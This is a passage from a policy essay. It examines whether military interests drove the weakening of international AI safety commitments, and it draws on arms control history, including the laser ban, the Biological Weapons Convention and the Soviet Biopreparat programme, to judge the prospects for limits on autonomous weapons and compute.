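Belfield also gives a practical reason for bringing in security agencies. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, divided the protection of model weights into five levels. In 2024 no company had reached the third, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. To reach the top levels, which protect against theft by foreign states, companies may need help from their own country's intelligence services. An NSA role in frontier AI therefore doesn't prove that anyone wanted weaker rules.

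Security arguments can also favour less testing. In the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli defended leaving open-weight models out of the voluntary American tests. He argued that users would soon alter these models so much that the test results would no longer apply, and that delays would help China. He added that defence users benefit from models that do not depend on one supplier's policies. This last argument reflects a military customer's interest, but Oktenli is an outside commentator, and officials have not given it as a reason for the exemption.

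### Eight commitments compared

In the table, "none public" means that no defence ministry or armed force is on record as objecting to the part that weakened.

| Commitment | Military use exempt from the start? | Objection from a defence body | Reason given or reported for the change | Rival cause that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, 2023 | Not expressly | None public | Paris hosts stressed access and investment | Growth policy |
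| Reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Partly | None public | The order hindered innovation | Change of government |
| Companies' promises to pause, Seoul, 2024 | Not expressly | None public | Competitors would carry on | Commercial competition |
| AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, 2024 | Yes | None public | Late standards and competitiveness | Lobbying, growth policy, trade pressure |
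| Council of Europe convention's duties on companies, 2024 | Yes | None public | The United States refused to bind companies | Protection of domestic industry |
| Britain's frontier AI bill, promised in 2024 | No text published | None public | Copyright and relations with Trump | Growth policy, trade pressure |
| Memorandum 25's forbidden uses, 2024 | No, military use was its subject | None public | Earlier policy had slowed military adoption | Change of government |
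| REAIM principles, 2026, with fewer signatories | No, military use was their subject | None public | Unease about concrete policies; transatlantic tension | Change of government in Washington |

The table lists no objections from defence officials, but this does not prove that they made none, since they can object in private. The EU minutes, for example, became public only because journalists obtained them. Still, something other than military interest could explain each change in the table, and nobody gave a military reason for the first six.

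Memorandum 25 is the strongest evidence for a military explanation, because Trump said openly that he wanted faster adoption. But Biden also wanted faster adoption when he forbade those uses, so military demand did not by itself require a president to remove the limits. The United States supported the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 while the Pentagon was already developing autonomous weapons, then withheld its support in 2026 under a new president. Military demand had grown in between, as the request for drones shows, so the change of president cannot fully explain the shift.

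The table also includes only commitments that weakened or started weak. Testing whether military interest was the cause requires comparing them with commitments that held, such as the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which survived the 2026 amendment. The same military exemption covers these duties and the ones that weakened, so it cannot explain why only some of them weakened.

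### When armed forces accept limits

Armed forces have given up weapons before. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to control weapons from medieval bans on the crossbow to the treaty on cluster munitions, and counted an attempt as a success only if states changed their behaviour. They argue that success depends on whether limits are desirable and feasible. Whether limits are desirable depends mostly on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Limits are feasible if they are clear, states are able to comply, each state can see whether the others do, and not too many states have to agree.

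They judged that it made little or no difference whether an agreement was legally binding. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, and have largely kept informal ones on the export of chemical and biological technology. In war, states held back because they feared the enemy would do the same to them. Germany never used gas in the Second World War against a power that could reply in kind. This suggests that the summit texts did not weaken simply because they were voluntary. But a government that drops a safety test at home provokes no retaliation, so it does not have the same reason to keep its promise.

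The next table compares autonomous weapons with one success and one failure. The last column applies the same conditions to the situation at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Small, because lasers that dazzle remain legal | Little for the United States, which had already stopped offensive work | Large for several armies |
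| Clear line | Yes: no lasers designed to blind permanently | Yes: no such weapons at all | Disputed |
| Can others see a breach? | No formal inspections | Rarely, because the work resembles civilian research | Rarely, because the difference lies in software |
| Result | No army has fielded them | A huge secret Soviet programme | No binding agreement |

The laser ban is narrow, and armies can still use lasers to disable enemy soldiers temporarily. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would similarly require armies to give up little, though outsiders could not see whether they complied.

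The Biological Weapons Convention began with better prospects than its history suggests. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, President Nixon had renounced offensive biological work in November 1969, more than two years before he signed the convention. The Soviet Union also signed, but it continued to expand its weapons programme. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network that eventually employed at least 30,000 people, some of them in factories that could make either medicines or weapons. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, some twenty years after the signing, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the programme, reports that western experts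 had still been unable to visit some of the Defence Ministry's sites.

The convention allowed no inspections. Negotiators later drafted a protocol to add some, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would create false confidence that such a ban could be verified, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. Scharre and Lamberth still class the convention as generally successful, with exceptions. One exception matters more to the argument about secrecy than the convention's overall record, because a military programme hidden inside a civilian industry broke a binding treaty for two decades. That breach can be explained without a change of government or a lobbying campaign. Dual-use AI offers military programmes at least as much cover as that industry did.

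*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later version of the same study, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see the risk that inspectors will learn how to defeat a weapon as an obstacle to arms control in general. One way around it is to restrict weapons by features that a rival can see from outside. Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads, because nobody could tell nuclear from conventional warheads at a distance. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on all small armed drones, including those that a soldier steers by hand. Inspectors could check such a ban far more easily than a rule about software, but it would be less desirable because armies would have to give up much more.

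Timing also matters. Scharre and Lamberth note that a weapon can be easier to ban before armies depend on it and before it has advocates inside the bureaucracy. That moment is passing for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be such an advocate.

Computing power may be easier to control. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A data centre for the largest training runs may also need as much electricity as a city, so governments could notice a large training run more easily than a hidden laboratory. This would help them enforce a limit on building new frontier models, but it would not show them what an army did with a finished model or help them detect a small one running on a drone.
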